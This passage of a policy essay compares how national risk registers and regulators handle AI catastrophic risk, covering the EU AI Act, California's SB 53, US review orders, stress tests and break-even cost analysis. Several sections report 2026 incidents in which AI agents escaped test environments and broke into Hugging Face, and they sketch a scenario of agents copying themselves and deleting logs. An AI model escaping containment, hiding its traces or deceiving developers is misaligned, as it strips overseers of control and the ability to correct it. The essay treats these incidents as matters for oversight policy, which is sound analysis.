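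The scales also give very different risks the same score at their extremes. In the 2023 edition, a scenario with more than 1,000 deaths qualified for the highest impact score, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would score the same as one that killed everyone. The lowest likelihood score covered anything below 0.2 percent, which includes both a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-billion chance. A matrix with these limits is adequate for floods, but it can't represent expert disagreement about extinction risk.

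### Three other countries

In its *Analyses of Crisis Scenarios*, Norway's civil protection directorate rates how uncertain each assessment is, as well as how likely and how serious the event would be. The uncertainty rating depends on how much relevant data is available, how well analysts understand the type of event, how far experts agree, and how much the result would change under different assumptions. A scenario in which humans lose control of AI would be very uncertain by all four criteria, so readers would at least know that its place in the ranking was provisional.

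In the Netherlands, a network of research institutes prepares the national risk analysis instead of the responsible ministries, which makes it harder for a ministry to play down a risk that would embarrass it. The network's experts give a lower and an upper estimate along with their best one. Neither country designed its method for AI, but both methods would preserve some of the disagreement that the British summary matrix leaves out.

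Canada has left AI out of its formal risk assessment and considered it in a more speculative exercise. The government's first *National Risk Profile* (2023) focused on earthquakes, wildfires and floods. In 2024 Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight office, asked several hundred people inside and outside government to rate 35 possible disruptions, and "Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked near the top. Britain similarly separates its risk register from its analysis of chronic risks. In both countries, the analysts who can consider new dangers have little influence over emergency plans.

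### British proposals after the pandemic

Covid-19 showed that a respected risk assessment could fail badly. In a debate in the House of Lords (2023), Lord Arbuthnot recalled an official's claim that governments around the world saw Britain's assessment as a gold standard. Officials had ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks, but they expected influenza. They had projected up to 100 deaths from a coronavirus, but about 211,000 people had died by the time of the debate.

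The officials had identified the hazard but planned for the wrong version of it. The same could easily happen with AI if a department prepared for criminals using AI to attack a water company and then faced AI agents that no criminal controlled.

Arbuthnot had chaired the House of Lords committee that wrote *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) after hearing 85 witnesses, some of them on AI. The committee concluded that the assessment was biased against unlikely but very severe risks and took too little account of how one failure can cause another. It warned that scores for likelihood and impact may give ministers false confidence. It also criticised the government for keeping too much secret, which left local emergency planners without information they needed.

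The committee proposed an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. The office would publish its own analysis, set standards and audit the country's preparedness. Under the existing arrangement, departments largely assessed their own work, and a department that found a gap in its plans had to either pay to fill it or admit that the gap remained.

A similar idea had appeared a few months earlier in *Future Proof* (2021), a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. The report, whose contributors included the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, recommended that the government adopt the three lines model that banks use. Departments would manage their own risks, a chief risk officer with a central office would challenge their work, and a separate institute would audit both. The reasoning was that a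 danger such as advanced AI affects so many departments that each can assume another is handling it, so a chief risk officer should be responsible for noticing when none of them is.

The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) accepted many of the committee's recommendations but promised only to consider the new office and the chief risk officer. Ministers wanted to avoid weakening the accountability of the people who manage each risk. This worry is reasonable, because a department may feel less responsible if it can point to a chief risk officer. In the three lines model, however, the department still owns the risk, and the central office only checks its work.

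Britain still seems to have no government chief risk officer of the kind either report proposed. In December 2022 the government announced a head of resilience, who works inside the Cabinet Office and so is not independent of ministers. The government has done more to improve its method and openness. It now assesses non-malicious risks over five years instead of two and publishes much more detail.

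In July 2024, the official Covid-19 Inquiry recommended an independent statutory body for preparedness, a range of scenarios for each risk instead of one, and an end to the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole country. The Cabinet Office is reviewing its method so that it can consider several scenarios per risk, and plans to start applying the lessons in 2027. It has taken a stronger lead in the largest emergencies, and is setting up panels of outside experts to examine whether the country is ready for them. It tested this approach in December 2025. But the Cabinet Office organises the panels itself, so they are less independent than the body the Lords wanted. In 2026, it also had a team challenge its internal assessment of the government's emergency capabilities for the first time, a practice known as red-teaming that *Future Proof* had recommended.

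Using several scenarios could be the most useful of these reforms for AI. A department could describe one incident that a company contains within hours and another that spreads for weeks, then ask experts how likely each is. Some of the hundredfold disagreement in the invented example might have arisen because the experts had different kinds of incident in mind.

### The American law on global catastrophes

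The US Congress went further than Britain in one respect, by requiring an assessment of the worst disasters. It passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously harm human civilisation or set it back worldwide, and defines human extinction separately. It requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess such risks over the next 30 years, covering pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. The first assessment was due within a year, and the agencies must repeat it every ten years.

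RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, carried out the work and published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. Among emerging technologies, it concentrated on AI. It concluded that overall catastrophic risk had been growing and would probably keep growing, mainly because of dangers that people create or influence, and that the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes was not growing.

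RAND's analysts thought AI could cause a catastrophe itself and could also make other catastrophes more likely, for instance by helping someone create a pathogen or by speeding up decisions in a nuclear crisis. They did not reduce this to a single probability, which would have been easier to place in a risk matrix but less honest. They recommended research to narrow the uncertainty, as well as plans that would still make sense if it could not be narrowed. Methods for deep uncertainty, which RAND helped to develop, are meant to produce such plans.

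The ten-year interval between assessments is too long for AI. It suits supervolcanoes, whose risk changes little in a decade, but ten years before RAND's report, no AI system could write a coherent page of text. By the early 2030s, when the next assessment is due, the report's analysis of AI will be useful mainly as a historical record.

Congress also required FEMA to add a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe to the federal emergency plans, and then test it in an exercise. No public version seems to have appeared by late 2026. In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draw up a National Risk Register for threats to infrastructure within 240 days. That deadline passed in November 2025, apparently without a public document.

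### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new body to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would make the report due around 1 February 2027.

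Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the Force's charter. The members will review AI risks and how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. Industry will remain mainly responsible for managing AI risk. The White House can extend the Force's work or hand it to a government agency. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are among the members, and the outside participants include investor David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. None of the people named in the article is an AI researcher.

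A risk analysis is supposed to start from an open question, but the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force have already answered part of theirs. Trump gave it the task of keeping America the world leader in AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A few days earlier, Clayton had rejected a pause and argued that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can handle harm from AI. He has also said "the risk of not being first is high", because an adversary with better AI would make other dangers worse.

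That may be true, and an analysis that ignored it would be incomplete. But speeding up to avoid falling behind could raise the risk of losing control. The Force would have to estimate both risks before it could say which matters more.

Board committees at the companies that signed the White House Accord aim to hold their first reviews by 31 January, a day before the Force's report is due. Unless the White House extends the deadline, the Force will have to judge industry's management of AI risk with little evidence of how well it works.

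### Whether a register changes anything

Critics of national risk registers often complain that governments write them and then ignore them. The Lords committee thought even a sophisticated assessment had little value without practical preparation, and Covid-19 was a strong example. Britain had ranked pandemic influenza at or near the top of its register for over a decade. Exercise Cygnus, a large exercise in 2016, showed that the country's plans were inadequate for a severe outbreak, and many of its recommendations were still unfinished when Covid-19 arrived.

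Risk registers sometimes lead to action. Britain added severe space weather, which can damage power grids and satellites, to its public register in 2012, and the Met Office opened a forecasting centre for it two years later. The Met Office was a natural choice to take responsibility for that risk, and the first step was cheap. An entry on loss of control of AI would also need a clear owner and a cheap first step to make a difference. For instance, the technology department could be required to hold an exercise with AI companies and power suppliers within a year and report to Parliament on what failed.

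Critics also complain that politicians influence which scenarios officials choose. This is possible because a reasonable worst case leaves out "highly unlikely extremes", and someone has to decide what counts as extreme. Past records limit that choice for floods, but experts disagree about whether a loss of control over AI is too unlikely to include. The British department that would probably be responsible for the risk also has to attract AI investment. It may still judge the danger fairly, but outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if independent institutes chose the scenarios, as in the Netherlands, and published the ones they rejected.

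The objection to a chief risk officer is that the post would have no power over departments. In Britain, ministers run their departments and the Treasury controls the money, so the officer could find a gap in the plans for AI but couldn't make anyone fill it. The experience of banks before 2008 also suggests that a risk department achieves little if others can ignore it.

Independent bodies can have influence without the power to give orders. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility can't stop a tax cut, but when the government announced large ones in September 2022 without the office's forecast, investors sold government bonds and the finance minister lost his job within weeks. The Climate Change Committee reports on the government's progress every year, and the law obliges ministers to respond. A chief risk officer with the same right to publish and to receive an answer could at least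 make it embarrassing for ministers to ignore a warning about AI. Investors wouldn't sell bonds because a minister ignored such a warning, however, so the officer would depend much more on Parliament and the press.

Several members of the Super Intelligence Force, by contrast, run federal departments and need only the president's permission to act on its findings. But the force is temporary, and if its members found that the president's wish to be first was increasing the danger, they would have to tell him so, even though he appointed them.

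## How regulators judge AI risk

A risk register helps officials prepare for an accident, but it places no duty on the companies that might cause one. A regulator can impose such duties if it has a law that sets out what companies must do, information about what they are doing, staff who can judge it, and a rule for deciding when a risk is too high. Aviation regulators have all four, at least on paper. Under their rule, the maker of an airliner must show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no AI regulator has published anything comparable.

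### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the law presumes such risk if a developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train the model. The European Commission can also designate other models. Article 55, set out in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires providers to test these models, partly by trying to make them misbehave, to assess and reduce the risks they pose across the EU, and to report serious incidents.

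The Act doesn't explain how to assess the risks, but companies can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). CSET called its safety chapter the clearest statement to date of what the EU expects from frontier developers. A company that signs the Code has to examine at least four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It writes scenarios for each and tests the model. It then estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If a risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that the company must report all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces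 these rules, before it puts the model on the market.

This is a proper risk analysis, but the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can object that the criteria are too lax, but it has no figure of its own to compare them with. Two companies could therefore estimate the same level of risk, make opposite decisions and both claim to have followed the Code.

Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few people have the necessary skills.

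Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused when it came out in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets its duties by other adequate means, according to *Article 55*, an annotated edition of the provision.

### Europe's first requests for information

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and, if necessary, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told the site that an order to stop using a system until its compliance is proven could hurt a company more than a fine.

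The Office sent its first formal requests within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models, some of them Chinese, had received questions about safety, and about twenty had received questions about copyright and training data. She also said that models were becoming harder to evaluate as they advanced, so the Commission had sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluators should assess them.

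The summer's incidents were the first real test of the law. The Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information because the documents they had published voluntarily were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. On 6 November it asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

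Any such case will depend on whether the law covers a model that a company is still testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

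Under that reading, a duty to prevent escapes would begin only after one had happened. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar approach, which treats the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case against OpenAI would be stronger if one of the models was already on sale in Europe. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, describes one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face as the company's flagship. If the courts side with the sceptical lawyers, Europe's strictest duties will not cover the stage at which these incidents took place.

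The unit that evaluates the models has 36 people, according to Stan's title. If all 36 worked only on the ten or so companies that received safety questions, there would be fewer than four for each company. The unit can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and on a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

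### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below extinction and closer to the scale of an industrial disaster.

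Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it might not have qualified on that ground, though it might have under another provision that covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls.

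California's law is clearer than the EU's about models that companies use internally. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from these models, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. But the state cannot block a model's release, and a company can easily meet its commitments if it commits to little in its framework. Penalties are also small, at up to $1 million per violation, whereas the EU could fine a company with $50 billion in annual sales up to $1.5 billion.

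Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. The companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire auditors a year earlier, but nobody can fine them if they don't. Companies will find it harder to drop a legally required audit when it becomes inconvenient. The audits' value will still depend on the standard the auditors apply. By 2028, developers will also probably have replaced today's models several times.

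### The unpublished American framework

The US federal government has chosen voluntary review. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Under the order's own terms, it cannot be read as creating a compulsory licence. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the White House stressed it was not overseeing all new models.

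Officials finished the framework for these reviews by their August deadline. The tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but only a few outsiders have seen it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which reviewed a draft (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

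Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer who knew them could train its model to look harmless on them. The government could still publish the procedure, including who reviews a model, how a company can object and what happens after a bad result, without helping anyone cheat.

The order gives the government access to skilled people at the NSA, expertise that Europe's regulators would like to have, but it requires nothing of developers. It also gives reviewers no power to stop the release of a model they find dangerous. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by PPC Land, expects American developers to take part anyway, if only to avoid stricter rules. Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted in the same article, objects that careful companies will volunteer while careless ones decline without consequences.

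American agencies can still use older laws after something has gone wrong. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and produce documents. The investigation could reveal a lot about the incidents of 2026, but it is a slow way for regulators to learn about the risks of the next model.

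### Stress tests

Like AI regulators, bank supervisors oversee companies that know more than they do, and have to prepare for crises whose probability nobody can calculate. One method they use is the stress test, in which the supervisor describes a severe crisis and each bank uses its own loan records to calculate what it would lose. Supervisors check the results. If a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, would fall below a set minimum, the bank has to raise more or pay out less.

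In the spring of 2009, American supervisors stress-tested the 19 largest banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. In 2025, the Bank of England tested British banks against a scenario in which the economy shrank by 5 percent, unemployment reached 8.5 percent and house prices fell by 28 percent. It did not have to say how likely this scenario was, because the test checks only whether the banks would survive it. This makes stress tests attractive under deep uncertainty.

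A stress test can be badly wrong if the scenario is too mild. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011 and needed a rescue three months later, partly because of its holdings of southern European government debt. The test had not included a default by a European government.

In its January 2026 report *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests. It argued that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were waiting to see what happened, and that this exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. For example, many firms that rely on similar AI models might all sell the same shares at once. Neither regulator promised a new test in its first public reply. The Bank said it had already taken active steps to assess the risks from AI, and the Authority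 said it would review the report.

The committee was concerned with financial firms that use AI, but a similar test could work for the companies that build it. A regulator could give every developer the same scenario, in which agents escape from a test environment on a Friday evening, copy themselves to rented computers and start deleting the logs. Each company would have to show, on a closed network, how quickly it noticed the escape, whether it could cut off the agents' access and how many copies survived. A company that took longer than a set time would have to suspend similar tests until it had fixed the problem. Regulators don't yet know what that time should be, whereas bank supervisors had decades of experience with capital requirements before they ran their first stress tests.

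### Why ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails here

Before adopting an expensive rule, regulators in many countries compare its costs with its benefits. For a rule on car brakes, they can use accident records to estimate how many crashes better brakes would prevent, and they have a standard money value for each death avoided.

The probability of a catastrophe that has never happened is someone's judgement, and a different judgement can reverse the answer, as it did for the power grid safeguard. The money value of a life is also a poor fit, because economists derive it from what people will pay or accept for small changes in their own risk, which is little guide to the loss of a whole society. Some analysts leave out benefits they can't estimate, which in effect counts them as zero and makes almost any rule against an unprecedented disaster look wasteful.

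Break-even analysis starts with a rule's cost, which is easier to estimate than its benefits, and works out how effective the rule would have to be to justify that cost. US government guidance has recommended this method since 2003 for rules whose benefits officials can't quantify, and the Department of Homeland Security has used it for measures against terrorism.

In an example with invented figures, a rule costs $5 billion a year and is meant to prevent a loss of $10 trillion. Dividing the cost by the loss gives 0.0005, so the rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. Whether such a cut is plausible depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

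| Yearly chance of the disaster without the rule | Share of the risk the rule has to remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.05% | All of it |
| 0.01% | The rule can't pay for itself |

People who disagree about whether the yearly chance of disaster is 1 percent or 0.1 percent can still discuss a more concrete question, which is how much of the risk a rule would remove. Suppose the rule requires inspectors to check the isolation of a test environment before any dangerous test. If half of the routes to disaster begin with an escape from a test, and inspectors would prevent one escape in five, the rule removes a tenth of the risk. It then pays for itself if the yearly chance of disaster is above 0.5 percent. Engineers can check the one-in-five estimate by reviewing past escapes to see which ones an inspector would have caught.

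The result also shows that a drastic measure needs much more evidence. To justify its cost, a halt to AI development that cost $1 trillion a year would have to cut the yearly chance of the same loss by ten percentage points, which is possible only if that chance is at least 10 percent to begin with.

Break-even analysis can mislead if the analyst leaves out part of the cost. If the inspections also delayed useful products worth $20 billion a year, the required cut would be five times as large, at 0.25 percentage points. A rule could even increase the risk by driving developers to a country with weaker controls. The $10 trillion figure, however, greatly understates the loss from a disaster that kills billions, since it is less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year. There is no agreed price for extinction, so officials can at best treat the break-even figure as an upper limit on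 how effective the rule has to be.

### Who has to prove what

Regulators also need to know which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In American chemicals law after 1976, it was usually the regulator, because the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. About 60,000 chemicals already on the market could stay there without new tests. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, and in 1991 a court overturned most of it. By contrast, American drug companies have had to show since 1962 that a new drug is both safe and effective before they can sell it.

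Those who want the burden of proof on AI developers argue that developers have the evidence, earn the profits and can't undo a catastrophe. If a company can't sell a model without good evidence of safety, it has a strong reason to pay for safety research. Their opponents reply that no one knows how to prove that a general-purpose model is safe, because people can use it for almost anything. An AI developer can't test everything its customers might ask in the way a drug company can test a drug on a few thousand patients with one disease. Demanding proof would therefore amount to a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor think that those who want to restrict freedom should have to justify the restriction.

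Some people want developers to have to prove that a model is safe, and others want regulators to have to prove that it is dangerous. Each side is right about what the other's rule would do. When neither safety nor danger can be proved, whoever has the burden of proof loses, so the rule decides the outcome before anyone has examined the model. It would be more useful to debate how much evidence developers must provide, and when.

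Current laws differ in how they divide the burden of proof. Under SB 53, California has to prove that a company broke its own framework or another of the law's requirements. The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on the company, which has to show that it has assessed its risks adequately, but not that its model is safe.

British law goes further for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The operator has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the risks are low enough, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. Britain began requiring safety cases for oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case allows for uncertainty because the operator can argue from several kinds of evidence, but it can also become a formality. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14, an official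 review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the fatal fault.

The burden on developers could also increase, like the measures in London's flood plan, as the warning signs become more serious. A developer whose model did badly on hacking tests would only have to report the results, while one whose agents had escaped could not run similar tests again until it showed that it had fixed the cause.

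### Dependence, capture and lost benefits

Any of these arrangements can fail if developers control what the regulator knows. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A legal duty to report is not enough in those cases, because the company first needs to monitor its agents well enough to notice an incident.

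The AI Office has opened an anonymous channel for employees and contractors, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. Through them, the Office could learn things a developer would rather not report. Regulators' access to models can depend on another government. According to PPC Land, Anthropic told the Commission in the spring that it needed American permission to share Mythos, a model very good at finding flaws in software. The two sides reached an agreement on 1 June, two months before the Commission could legally demand access.

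Regulators can also come to serve the companies they supervise, which economists call capture. This can happen even where safety standards are strict and numerical, as in aviation. The US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and congressional investigators later found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software involved in both crashes. AI regulators are at greater risk of capture because they have to hire from the few companies they supervise and learn the subject from them.

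Large companies may also support rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat". Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, were largely left out of the preview of the American framework. Their exclusion is a better argument for publishing the framework than for having none. Exemptions, like the revenue threshold for SB 53's main duties, also help small developers.

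Governments can misuse a regulator too. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could be used against companies in conflict with the government, such as Anthropic. His fear is plausible because in February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge then blocked the decision as retaliatory.

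The best evidence for the objection that regulation blocks benefits comes from medicine. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, insisted on more evidence about thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children in other countries. But the agency's caution also made American heart patients wait years longer than Europeans for beta blockers. Regulators get much more blame for approving a drug too early than too late, because people can identify the children harmed by a drug like thalidomide, but not the patients who would have lived if a drug had come sooner.

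AI could bring new medicines and cheaper energy, and people would lose real benefits if regulators held it back for years. A 30-day review would cost much less. If a new model were worth $100 billion a year to the public, again an invented figure, a 30-day delay would cost about $8 billion. By the break-even arithmetic, one such review a year would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by about 0.08 percentage points. It could do that only if the reviewers could find a dangerous flaw within the month and had the power to delay the release.
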